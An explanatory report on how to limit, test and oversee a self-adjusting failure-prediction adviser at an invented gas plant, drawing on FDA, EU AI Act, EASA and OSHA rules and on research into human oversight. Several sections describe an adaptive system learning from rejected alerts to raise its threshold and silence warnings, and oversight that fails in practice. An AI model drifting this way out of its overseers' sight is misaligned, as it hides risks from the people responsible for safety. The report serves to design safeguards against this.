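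The cap of 25 per cent also has a meaning in terms of cost. When a raised threshold suppresses an alert at probability *p*, the plant keeps the compressor running at an expected loss of *p* × *C_M*, when it could have shut down at an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × *C_F*. The extra loss is

*p* × *C_M* − (1 − *p*) × *C_F* = *p* × (*C_F* + *C_M*) − *C_F*

The extra loss from suppressing an alert is zero when *p* is at the correct threshold, *C_F* / (*C_F* + *C_M*). If *p* is higher than that by a fraction *c*, the extra loss is *c* × *C_F*. With a 25 per cent cap and accurate estimates, a suppressed alert costs the plant at most a quarter of a needless shutdown on average. At a threshold of 0.0396, the maximum rises to 0.98 of a needless shutdown. Managers who find it hard to choose a percentage can instead decide how much they would accept losing per suppressed alert, bearing in mind that these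 losses add up over many alerts.

A cap on each parameter does not limit their combined effect. Suppose the adviser lowers all its estimates by 20 per cent and also raises the alert threshold from 0.02 to 0.025. A compressor that the reference version would have rated at 0.03 is now rated at 0.024, so the supervisor receives no alert. An alert requires a rating of at least 0.03125 from the reference version, which is 56 per cent above the original threshold, although neither parameter moved by more than a quarter. The plant therefore also needs a limit on the advice itself, such as a maximum share of last year's readings on which the current and reference versions may disagree.

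The 5 per cent step limit is still useful because it keeps a faulty sensor from shifting the threshold far overnight. But it does not limit how often the adviser can change the threshold, so if the supervisor rejects one alert every night, the adviser reaches its cap in four nights. A minimum interval between steps gives people time to notice the changes. When a parameter reaches its cap, the adviser should stop changing it and notify the parameter owner, because either the plant has changed or the feedback is misleading.

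### The test and the way back

The plant can also test changes, which can stop a bad change when a cap would only limit the damage. One such test is replay, which runs stored inputs through a chosen version of the adviser to see what it would have advised. A reasonable minimum is that the changed version must raise an alert for every stored defect that the reference version caught. The plant could also allow the adviser to raise the threshold only if crews inspected the compressors behind the rejected alerts. Under that condition, the 14 rejections would have produced no change unless somebody had opened the machines.

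Dangerous failures are rare, so a replay test may have too few recorded cases to be reliable. Suppose the plant wants to be 95 per cent confident that a changed version catches at least 95 per cent of defects. A version that caught only 95 per cent would catch all of *n* stored defects with probability 0.95^*n*, which first falls below 5 per cent at *n* = 59. The plant would need 59 recorded defects, and the changed version would have to catch every one. A single site may never collect that many. The provider could pool records from several sites, but their compressors may differ. If it can't pool records, the plant has good reason to keep the permitted range narrow.

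Repeated testing on the same records is also a problem because an adviser that tries many changes will eventually find one that happens to suit those cases. In its guidance on planned changes to medical software, the FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this. A plant could reserve newer records for testing and keep them out of the learning process.

The conditions for reverting should be specific enough that nobody has to debate them at night. At the gas plant, the adviser could go back to the reference version when:

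- a crew finds a defect that the reference version would have flagged and the current version did not;
- the sensor supplier changes a filter without notice;
- the records needed for the test are missing or corrupt.

Restoring the whole reference version is safer than restoring a single parameter. If the adviser raised its threshold to compensate for estimates that ran high, restoring only the threshold would bring back the excess alerts, while restoring only the estimates would leave the threshold too high. But the reference version may itself give poor advice after a year of bearing wear, so the plant has to test it on recent data from time to time.

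### Described changes under the FDA's plans

A medical device manufacturer in the United States generally needs a new submission to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Congress created an exception in December 2022. The FDA may now authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new submission. The agency issued its guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the same three parts in the August version.

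The first part, the Description of Modifications, lists the planned changes. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can verify, and the changes must keep the device within its intended use. For example, "Improve the model as data arrive" would be too vague, but "Retrain on new data from the same type of sensor to reduce false alarms" would be closer to what the FDA recommends if the manufacturer added a performance target.

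The Modification Protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make each change. It covers how the manufacturer will collect training and test data and keep them separate, retrain the model, test its performance against set pass marks, and release the update, including what it will tell users. The manufacturer should compare the changed device with the original device and the last modified version. Comparing it only with the last version would allow the same kind of drift as the gas plant's 5 per cent limit. If a change fails its test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the cause, it records the failure and does not make the change.

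The third part, the Impact Assessment, evaluates the benefits and risks of each change separately, then the effect of one change on another, and finally the cumulative effect of all the changes. The last step would catch the combination of lower estimates and a higher threshold.

One of the agency's hypothetical examples, which closely resembles the gas plant, is an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its manufacturer wants fewer false alarms. The plan allows retraining if false alarms fall significantly while sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. The gas plant's rule has no such condition, so it would keep reducing alerts however many failures the adviser missed.

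The authorisation covers the method as well as the result. In the same example, the manufacturer later notices that the retrained monitor can also predict instability before it begins. Advertising this would require a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. In the ventilator example, the manufacturer makes a planned change but has to judge the results against a different standard from the plan's, so it also needs a new submission. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan would generally be selling an adulterated and misbranded device, and the FDA can take legal action.

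The agency is more tentative about changes that software implements by itself. In its December 2024 text, it accepts that a plan may include them but notes their "additional degree of complexity". It suggests that manufacturers define "boundaries or guardrails" for the range of automatic updates and discuss them with the agency before applying. According to Brown and Szewczyk, the August 2025 version also covers both automatic and manual updates. In all six hypothetical examples in the 2024 text, however, the manufacturer tests the new version before releasing it, so a provider that wants its adviser to learn online may apply but has no worked example to follow.

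Other countries may adopt similar plans. In 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum finalised a document on how regulators can do so, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also allows for changes that the provider describes in advance. It applies its strictest requirements to high-risk systems, which must pass a conformity assessment before they go on the market or into service. The gas plant's adviser could be high-risk, depending on what the plant supplies and whether the adviser counts as a safety component, because the Act's high-risk list includes safety components used in running critical infrastructure such as gas supply.

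Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment for such a change. Under the same article, changes to a system that continues to learn do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and included them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

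Article 15(4) requires providers of such systems to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The gas plant's problem with rejected alerts fits this description closely, because the supervisor's response to one recommendation shapes the next. A provider that had documented the 5 per cent rule in advance would still have to explain how it deals with this feedback loop.

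Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer or other third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on the provider's obligations, if the system remains high-risk. Liability after a modification is a separate matter, but a plant's engineers would want to know who is liable before they change the system's settings.

It can be hard to tell whether an ordinary change is a substantial modification. CERRE gives three variants of its recruitment example, in which a retailer's personnel department lowered the cut-off for its shortlist. The retailer might use the system for all advertised jobs instead of entry-level ones, retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, or accept an update in which the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model. CERRE does not say that any of these is definitely a substantial modification. Much depends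 on what the first assessment anticipated.

The most sensible test for the lowered cut-off is whether the provider assessed the system across the range of settings it offers. If the gas plant's provider tested thresholds up to 0.025 and documented the results, a process safety manager who selects 0.024 is using an option the provider foresaw. A manager who enters 0.04 has gone beyond the tested range, even if the settings page accepts the number. The provider could prevent most disputes by making the page accept only values within that range.

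This gives providers a reason to define a wide range in the first assessment, since they will then need fewer new assessments later. CERRE notes that how widely to define the range is a strategic choice for providers. But a provider that chooses a wide range has to show that the system meets the requirements at both ends of the range and in combination with the system's other parameters. For the gas plant, this would require more recorded defects than the plant is likely to have.

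The EU's Blue Guide to product rules can help with borderline changes. As CERRE summarises it, a change is substantial if it goes beyond the manufacturer's original assessment, it introduces a new danger or worsens a known one, and the product then needs extra protection. Manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect. Draft guidance under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies a similar test to software updates, based on whether they change the likelihood or impact of known risks. By that standard, raising an alert threshold deserves close attention even if no code changes, because it makes a missed failure more likely.

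Neither approach fully deals with many small changes. A provider could release ten minor updates and end up with a very different system. CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically reassess whether a series of updates has added up to a substantial modification, and says they should weigh this against the burden on companies. At least for numerical parameters, a cap on change from the reference version provides the same check continuously and with much less work. A replaced model has no simple percentage of change, so periodic reassessment seems worth the effort in that case.

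Connected systems, like those in CERRE's hypothetical hospital, are even harder to handle because the law assesses each system separately. Until regulators decide how to treat connected systems, a deployer can require its suppliers by contract to announce recalibrations in advance, and can test the downstream systems each time a supplier announces one.

### When the EU rules apply

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk AI systems. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for critical infrastructure, now apply from 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than before, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products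 already covered by EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the same two dates.

A further exemption covers high-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date. According to the compliance company Modulos, these stay outside the obligations until their design changes significantly, although systems used by public authorities face a separate deadline. It is unclear how this applies to an adviser that changes itself. A plant that installs one in early 2027 could argue that the design is the learning method, which stays the same, while a regulator could argue that the model no longer resembles the original. A complete record of the changes would help either side make its case.

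In June 2026, CERRE described the European Commission's guidelines on substantial modification as still forthcoming. The Commission had by then published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists other planned guidelines, including on risk management and quality management. CERRE wants the modification guidelines to include lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial, like the lists that already exist for medical software. Until such lists exist, a provider can best protect itself by precisely describing the permitted range in its first assessment.

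### Why aviation excludes online learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a stricter approach. Its proposal NPA 2025-07, published in November 2025, contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, which do not cover online learning. To improve a machine-learning system under such rules, engineers have to retrain it on the ground, gather new evidence and release a new version.

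In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) explains that a machine-learning model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it". The agency therefore expects evidence about how the developers selected and labelled the data, how the model performs within its declared operating conditions, and which configuration is in use. If a model keeps learning in flight, part of its training data does not yet exist when the agency approves it, so the developers cannot provide evidence about that part. The agency also warns that "in the loop" humans are not enough by themselves, so a pilot's or controller's power to reject advice would not make up for the missing evidence.

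In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, with comments due by 12 August. The draft extends the agency's work to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which the human user may be remote or absent. Neither the agency's announcement nor its September conference paper mentions any opening for online learning. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, does not require learning in flight, because developers can do all the training in a simulator and lock the result before an aircraft carries it.

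Each regulator would treat the gas plant's adviser differently. Under a plan like the FDA's, the provider could describe automatic threshold changes of up to 0.025 and a test for each, and the agency might accept or refuse the plan. Under the AI Act, the same changes would not count as substantial if the provider had documented them in the first assessment and stayed within the limits set there. Under EASA's proposal, the adviser could collect the evidence, but people would have to release every new threshold.

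These differences follow partly from how quickly evidence arrives. A hospital group can test a sepsis model on tens of thousands of patients in a year, and it has good reason to adapt the model because patients differ between sites. Serious aircraft failures are so rare that a few months of data cannot show that a new version is safe. A single gas plant with a handful of recorded defects is closer to aviation, which is a good argument for requiring approval by default there and allowing automatic changes only to parameters with frequent, direct feedback.

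### Management of change on a process site

Gas and chemical plants had rules about changes long before they had learning software. In the United States, the process safety management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to process chemicals, technology, equipment and procedures. Before a change, the employer must consider its technical basis, its effect on safety and health, any changes needed to operating procedures, how long it will last and who must authorise it. The employer must also inform and train affected workers before starting up the changed process. Only replacements in kind, which satisfy the original design specification, are exempt. In the EU, the Seveso III Directive requires sites with major hazards to have procedures for planning modifications.

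OSHA's standard dates from 1992 and doesn't mention software that changes itself. If an engineer at the gas plant raised the alert threshold from 0.02 to 0.0243 by hand, most sites would require a review. The alarm management standard ISA-18.2, which many process plants follow, makes management of change a regular stage in the life of an alarm. It would be odd if the same change escaped review because a program had made it. Automating the change doesn't make the compressor any safer, and it may mean that nobody at the plant has considered the change at all.

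Adjusting an alert threshold within an approved range is only partly comparable to adjusting a valve. A controller moves valves thousands of times a day without review because engineers have reviewed the range within which it may move them, so it is reasonable to argue that threshold changes within an approved range are also normal operation. However, instruments show a valve's effect on the process within minutes, while an error in an alert threshold can remain hidden until a machine fails, because the threshold determines whether anyone hears about a problem.

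The most practical solution is to review the permitted range once, as a single change. The plant would assess the worst combination of settings within the range, not only the starting point, and answer OSHA's questions for that combination. Changes within the range would need a record but no separate review. Changes that go beyond the range, or that alter the range itself, the update rule or the test, would go through the full procedure. The approval should also have an end date, so that the plant has to review the range again, for example after an overhaul.

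The duty to inform and train workers beforehand is harder to reconcile with online learning, because a plant cannot train its shift supervisors for a value the adviser will choose overnight. The plant can instead train them for the range, by showing them what the alerts look like at 0.02 and at 0.025, and display the current value at the start of each shift. If the range is too wide for this training to make sense, it is also too wide for automatic changes.

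### What tight limits cost

A strict cap also blocks good changes, sometimes including those the plant bought an adaptive system to make. Suppose a new feed gas doubles the risk of a compressor failure. For a certain vibration pattern, the reference version estimates the risk at 0.015, but the true figure is now 0.03. If the plant applies the 25 per cent cap to estimates as well, the adviser can raise this one only to 0.01875, which is below the threshold. The supervisor receives no alert, and the expected cost of each day of running exceeds the cost of stopping by half the cost of a needless shutdown. In the chest X-ray tests described earlier, performance also fell when the researchers left the model little room to adjust.

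The gas plant can avoid much of this loss by setting different limits on upward and downward changes. A missed failure costs 49 times as much as a needless shutdown, so the adviser could have wide freedom to raise its risk estimates and very little to lower them. The limits would be reversed for the threshold, because lowering it produces more alerts. In the feed gas example, the adviser would raise the estimate to 0.03 as soon as inspections supported it, and the supervisor would receive the alert. The freedom to produce more alerts also needs a limit, because operators who receive too many needless alerts learn to ignore them. However, staff will notice an excess of alerts far sooner than a shortage.

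When the system reaches a cap, a person can also decide whether it may adapt further, but the plant must then wait for that decision. At half a needless shutdown per day, a three-day wait for the process safety manager would mean one and a half needless shutdowns. A plant that expects abrupt changes in its feed gas can arrange faster approval for them, or test a second version for the new gas in advance and let the supervisor switch to it.

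Some experimental evidence suggests that adapting within firm limits can still be worthwhile. Ghanem simulated 1,000 cyber attacks on a small manufacturing site and compared four ways of running its defences. All four had the same absolute limits, such as never altering safety logic and never blocking critical traffic without approval. The attacker disrupted the physical process in 24.7 per cent of cases against the ordinary fixed defences and in 13.1 per cent against improved fixed ones. Simple rules that tightened the defences when a threshold was crossed cut this to 7.1 per cent, though with more false alarms, and a learned policy cut it to 3.3 per cent.

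The result applies only loosely to the gas plant. It comes from one simulated site, and the policy varied the site's defences instead of changing its own parameters during operation. It also concerns attackers who act within hours, where a slow response is harmful. Bearings wear over months, so a plant would lose little by waiting for a manager's approval.

The plant can measure how its limits affect the advice. Each time a cap blocks a change, the adviser can store the value it would have chosen, and engineers can later check by replay whether that value would have given better advice. If the blocked changes to bearing failure rates turn out to be right month after month, the process safety manager has grounds to widen that range. If the blocked threshold increases mostly follow nights when production was behind schedule, the manager has grounds to switch off the 5 per cent rule.

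## Assigning who checks and who can override

At the invented gas plant, the three kinds of override (rejecting a recommendation, reversing a parameter change and switching the adviser off) each require different information, and something different takes over after each. The plant could divide the powers like this:

| Power | Who holds it | What they must see | What takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
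| Reject one recommendation | Shift supervisor | *p*, the current threshold, the main readings behind the estimate, and any recent parameter changes | The supervisor's judgement, backed by fixed alarms and an automatic trip |
| Reverse a parameter change | Process safety manager (the parameter owner) or a named deputy | Old and new values, the feedback behind the change, and the alerts each version would have given | The reference version, with learning paused |
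| Switch the adviser off | Supervisor or manager, but only the manager may switch it on again | Missing data, implausible estimates or other signs of malfunction | Fixed alarms, extra inspection rounds and the automatic trip |

The supervisor should be able to reject a recommendation without asking permission, and to shut the compressor down even when the adviser has made no recommendation. A rejection should affect only one machine on one night, so the adviser should not learn from it until a crew has inspected the machine.

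Reversing a change does little good if the adviser soon repeats it. If the manager resets the threshold to 0.02 but leaves the 5 per cent rule running, one rejected alert a night returns the threshold to 0.0243 in four nights. The manager therefore has to pause the learning as well as restore the old version.

The manager will rarely be on site at night, so the supervisor also needs limited authority to restore the reference version when an agreed condition occurs, such as an unannounced change to a sensor filter. Decisions to raise the threshold or approve a new reference version can wait until the manager is at work.

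It should be easy to switch the adviser off and harder to switch it back on, because a tired supervisor may want the alerts back before anyone has found the fault. Switching it off also creates a hazard, because the compressor keeps running and the screen shows no alerts, as it would if the machine were healthy. The display has to show clearly that the adviser is off, and somebody has to start the extra inspection rounds.

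### Four conditions for effective oversight

Someone formally given a power may still be unable to use it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that a person oversees a system effectively only if they meet four conditions.

The first is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much an overseer needs depends on the setting. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, whereas someone overseeing a program that assesses university applications may only need to overrule its output and report problems to the provider. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. The manager's reset is close to a pseudo-option because it lasts only four nights.

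Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which action would help. This knowledge need not be perfect. A supervisor who sees an alert at *p* = 0.03 may know enough to deal with that compressor. But if nobody has told the supervisor that the threshold is now 0.0243, they cannot know that a second compressor, at *p* = 0.024, would have produced an alert last week.

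Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. Boredom or severe lack of sleep can remove it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles whose job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander. Night shifts at a well-run gas plant are also uneventful.

Finally, the person must have fitting intentions: they must want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. Conflicts can arise when the same person oversees a system and uses its advice. A supervisor whose bonus depends on output has a reason to welcome a rising threshold, so the plant should give authority over the threshold to someone without that incentive.

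According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are also the conditions for moral responsibility. A plant that hides threshold changes from its supervisors therefore can't reasonably hold them responsible for the alerts they never received. But each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough. Their account is useful for identifying oversight that exists only on paper, but not for certifying that a particular arrangement will work.

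### Oversight of air traffic control and insulin delivery

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, people correct individual outputs. In the systemic layer, they oversee the whole system, including how staff use it. In the compliance layer, they enforce regulations and contracts, such as when a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining based on patient reports.

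Their paper includes a template for planning oversight. Users first describe the task, the AI system, the people working with it and the organisation around them. For each layer of oversight, they then describe the overseers, their tools, and how they monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. The layers contain roles, so one person may appear in several. When the team tried the template on a hiring system, they found that two official overseers might each leave the work to the other.

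In the air traffic control example, software predicts traffic 20 to 30 minutes ahead, forecasts collisions and recommends routes that avoid them. In the real-time layer, controllers accept, modify or override the recommendations, and their supervisors monitor the workload across several sectors of airspace.

The systemic layer consists of experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers. They examine logs of accepted and rejected recommendations, including intermediate steps such as the wind estimates behind a predicted path. They review trends weekly or monthly, and a changed system often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it. Compliance officers and auditors, who are separate from operations, can demand evidence or suspend a system. Many organisations have a basic backup with just enough functions to land every aircraft safely if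 the main systems become unusable.

The completed template is less clear about who may switch the software off. One entry allows both controllers and supervisors to disable a malfunctioning system, while another leaves decisions about activation to supervisors. The template lists unclear responsibilities between controllers and supervisors as a way oversight could fail. The gas plant can avoid this problem by naming one role to hold each power at each time of day.

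Automated insulin delivery for people with type 1 diabetes divides the work very differently. A sensor measures glucose, and software adjusts the background supply of insulin through a pump, often while the patient is asleep. The patient enters meals and has the final say over suggested doses. The patient is also the overseer in the real-time layer, sometimes helped by a parent or school nurse. They can check a doubtful reading with a finger-prick test or suspend the automation at any time. Clinicians and the manufacturer form the systemic layer, with routine reviews every quarter.

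Unlike a shift supervisor, patients can feel shakiness or sweating that warns them the sensor is wrong. But the template describes their monitoring as continuous, and they can't monitor while asleep, so safety at night depends on the alarms waking someone. The example has no compliance layer, although medical regulators supervise these devices closely. Gaube and colleagues let each team decide which layers to fill in.

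In both examples, people adjust the models and settings, so neither template has an entry for changes that the system makes to itself. The gas plant has to add one. The oversight part of its template might look like this:

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Shift supervisor | Process safety manager, with a contact at the provider | Safety auditor who does not report to production |
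| What they monitor | Alerts, the current threshold and the state of the machine, throughout the shift | Parameter changes, rejections and inspection results, every week | Records of changes, tests and training, twice a year and after incidents |
| When they act | An alert arrives, or the readings and the advice disagree | A parameter reaches its cap, or crews find faults that raised no alert | Staff have skipped checks, or a parameter is outside its permitted range |
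| What they can do | Reject advice, stop the compressor, switch the adviser off, restore the reference version in agreed cases | Reverse changes, pause learning, narrow the permitted range | Suspend the adviser or order a review |

The maintenance crews gather the best evidence about the compressor, but no layer includes them. The plant needs to give them a direct way to report problems to the manager, such as a cracked impeller on a machine the adviser had rated as healthy.

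Gaube and colleagues wrote the examples themselves to see whether the template was usable. The examples show that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but they don't yet show that plants or hospitals using it have fewer accidents.

### When a person cannot act in time

Oversight by a person can prevent harm only if

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to act < time until harm

Suppose a seal on the gas plant's compressor fails and harm follows within 20 minutes. The supervisor needs 5 minutes to notice the problem, 10 to diagnose it and 8 to shut the machine down. That adds up to 23 minutes, so even a skilled and conscientious supervisor would be too late to prevent the harm. The plant needs an automatic trip, a device that stops the compressor when a measured value passes a fixed limit.

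The plant could save time instead. A louder alarm that cut noticing to 1 minute would bring the total to 19 minutes, but that one-minute margin disappears if the supervisor is on the telephone. A standing order to shut down without a diagnosis would bring the total to 13 minutes, but the supervisor would still have to be at the desk and willing to stop production because of one alarm. The plant should also measure these times in drills, preferably at night, because people tend to underestimate how long they need to understand an unfamiliar fault.

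The trip has to be independent of the adviser, with its own sensor, limit and means of stopping the machine, none of which the adviser can change. If both used the same vibration sensor, one faulty filter could disable both. The trip should also respond to a physical measurement, such as vibration or gas concentration, rather than to *p*, because an adviser that learned to underestimate *p* would also weaken the trip.

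A trip acts only after something measurable has gone wrong, so it cannot replace the adviser. The adviser's estimate covers the next 24 hours, which usually leaves time for an inspection or an orderly shutdown. The supervisor should not be able to cancel a trip in progress, but people still decide when the compressor may restart.

The same test applies to slower dangers. Without a cap, one rejected alert a night silences alerts at *p* = 0.03 after nine nights. If the manager reads a weekly report, needs two days to find the cause and takes one more to restore the reference version, the correction can take up to ten days, so weekly review is too slow. The plant can notify the manager of every change, or rely on the 25 per cent cap, which works even if nobody is paying attention.

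### What Articles 14 and 26(2) of the EU AI Act require

If the adviser counts as a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act, Article 14 requires the provider to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The Digital Omnibus postponed this duty but did not change its wording. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026. None of the clauses specifically mentions learning systems, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

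| Clause | Requirement | What it means when the adviser adapts |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use | Oversight has to work for every version that learning produces, not only the first |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse | The provider should expect some supervisors to reject alerts for production reasons, and consider what the adviser learns from them |
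| 14(3) | Measures match the risk, autonomy and context; the provider builds them in or identifies them for the deployer | A wider permitted range calls for stronger measures, such as faster notice of changes |
| 14(4)(a) | Overseers can understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Training on the original version is not enough; they need to know what has changed |
| 14(4)(b) | Overseers remain aware that they may rely on the system too much | They may be trusting a record that an earlier version earned |
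| 14(4)(c) | Overseers can interpret the output correctly | They need the current threshold, because it determines what the absence of an alert means |
| 14(4)(d) | Overseers can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A rejection should not alter later advice without their knowledge |
| 14(4)(e) | Overseers can intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | The plant needs a tested fallback, and a way to stop the learning separately |

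Article 14(5) requires two people to confirm matches made by certain biometric identification systems, so it does not apply to the gas plant. The plant could still require two people to sign off on any change that makes alerts less frequent.

Of the three powers, rejecting a recommendation falls under 14(4)(d) and switching the adviser off falls under 14(4)(e). No clause specifically covers reversing a parameter change, because "output" most naturally means the advice and not the settings behind it. The best basis for this power is probably the duty to let people "intervene in the operation" of the system. A deployer that wants the power to reverse parameter changes should write it into the contract with its provider.

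For decision support, a safe state has to include a way to warn the operator after the system stops. A robot arm is usually safe once it stops moving, but when a decision-support system stops, the compressor keeps running and nobody receives the system's alerts.

Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For a self-adjusting adviser, competence includes understanding which feedback changes the system, and training has to continue as the system changes. Authority should be in writing, so that a supervisor who needs to stop the compressor at night can show the production manager that they are allowed to. Support includes time for the weekly review and a contact at the provider who answers the phone. A process safety manager who is given this task on top of a full workload has the authority but not the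 support.

### The case against relying on human oversight

Some critics think that requirements like these can do harm. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) summarises a 2022 review by Ben Green of 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that the policies require checks that, according to the evidence, people cannot reliably perform. The requirement still reassures officials and the public, so it can help to legitimise a flawed system that might otherwise have met more resistance. According to Sterz and colleagues, Green proposes that institutions should have evidence that people can oversee a system before requiring them to oversee it.

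The gas plant's supervisor can't accept or reject an alert that never arrives. The provider could easily overlook this and answer an engineer's objection to the 5 per cent rule by saying that a supervisor makes the final decision anyway.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection watchdog for EU institutions, similarly warns that organisations may test a system less thoroughly because they expect people to catch its mistakes. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines common assumptions about oversight, including that operators will notice errors, have the authority to act and know what to do. One example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended unsafe or incorrect cancer treatments in a number of cases. Its providers assumed that doctors would correct it, but many doctors lacked the time to challenge it or did not understand it well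 enough to do so.

The EDPS also cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge observed that companies automate a task because a machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the same operator to check the machine. The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations in real time, so they can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Self-adjustment makes this harder because the operator's sense of what is acceptable comes partly from earlier versions of the system.

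When operators rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS suggests that the deployer treat the system as if it were acting autonomously. The gas plant could apply this advice by assuming in its safety assessment that the supervisor shuts the plant down at every alert and otherwise keeps it running. If the result is unacceptable, the plant should not approve the system just because a supervisor is present.

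Financial regulators' doubts also grew in 2026, mainly about having a "human in the loop", a person who reviews or approves what a system does. In February, Jakubowski (2026) reported in *BoE told 'human-in-the-loop' model is breaking down as AI scales* that industry participants saw existing control concepts under strain as generative AI and autonomous agents moved into core processes. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more than having a human in the loop.

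The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a June discussion in which members from banks, technology companies and research observed that firms rely widely on a human in the loop, although this may not be practical in every context. They suggested more testing through simulated crises, including tests of how systems respond to unexpected data. These were the members' opinions, not the Bank's policy.

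In September the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights joined the critics, calling for a dedicated AI law and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). In a passage Crick quotes, the committee says the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement. The reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach a view the system has not simply shaped. The government's deadline to respond has since passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

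Much of this criticism comes from finance and from automated decisions about individuals, such as those in benefits or policing. Feedback on a decision about a compressor is clearer than feedback on a welfare claim, because a crew can open the compressor and inspect it. But Bainbridge's argument is about industrial automation, so it applies directly.

### The defenders' reply

Defenders accept much of the evidence but draw a different conclusion. Sterz and colleagues call the research mixed and cite cases in which operators identified automated systems' errors. Training that exposes people to such errors can help them recognise later ones, but such measures have not helped consistently.

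Dividing the work better may help more than greater vigilance. In one method that Sterz and colleagues describe, the system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead with it. If it has several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people restricted to the proposed answers made more accurate decisions. The gas plant could adapt this method by having an engineer review borderline estimates, though it would still need the trip for cases where the adviser gives a wrong estimate with high confidence.

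The defenders also see oversight as one safeguard among several. Gaube and colleagues say that it cannot address every risk, and Crick describes control as a property of the whole system, including its organisation, rather than of an override button. The EDPS itself wants human oversight to complement sound design. Hardly anyone in this dispute defends relying on a single reviewer who can override the system. The disagreement is mainly about whether organisations can meet the conditions for effective oversight in practice, and whether they should have to prove beforehand that they can.

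The critics are right about the real-time layer for a self-adjusting adviser, because a supervisor cannot detect drift from a single alert. The defenders have a better case for the systemic layer, provided the manager has time set aside to review the records.

The plant can test this in a training simulator, where an engineer could quietly raise the threshold from 0.02 to 0.0243 and record who notices and how long it takes. If nobody notices, the plant should not count human detection as a safeguard against that change and should tighten the permitted range instead. The test would give the plant at least some of the evidence that Green asks for.

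### Pressure not to override

People who can see that a system is wrong may still go along with it. Poland's public employment service used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Job centre advisers could override its choice, but according to the EDPS they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

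Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients between 2016 and 2019, had a similar problem. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but targets rewarded them for issuing more, and many approved notices without a proper review. Staff could in theory stop a notice, but the scheme undermined what Sterz and colleagues call fitting intentions.

Paperwork can have the same effect. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand if they think they would struggle to explain overriding it. But feeling accountable can also make people more attentive, so abolishing all reports would be a mistake.

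When the adviser at the gas plant recommends a shutdown, production targets put pressure on the supervisor to reject the advice. Most alerts prove needless, so a supervisor who rejects them will also usually appear to have been right. When the adviser issues no alert, the supervisor is under pressure to keep the compressor running, because a supervisor who stops a healthy one has nobody else to blame for the lost production.

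The plant can reduce both pressures by waiting until the machine is safe, then asking the supervisor for the same short explanation whether they followed the advice or rejected it. Managers should judge the decision by what the supervisor knew at the time, and should not rank supervisors by how many shutdowns they order, since the easiest way to improve that figure is to ignore alerts.

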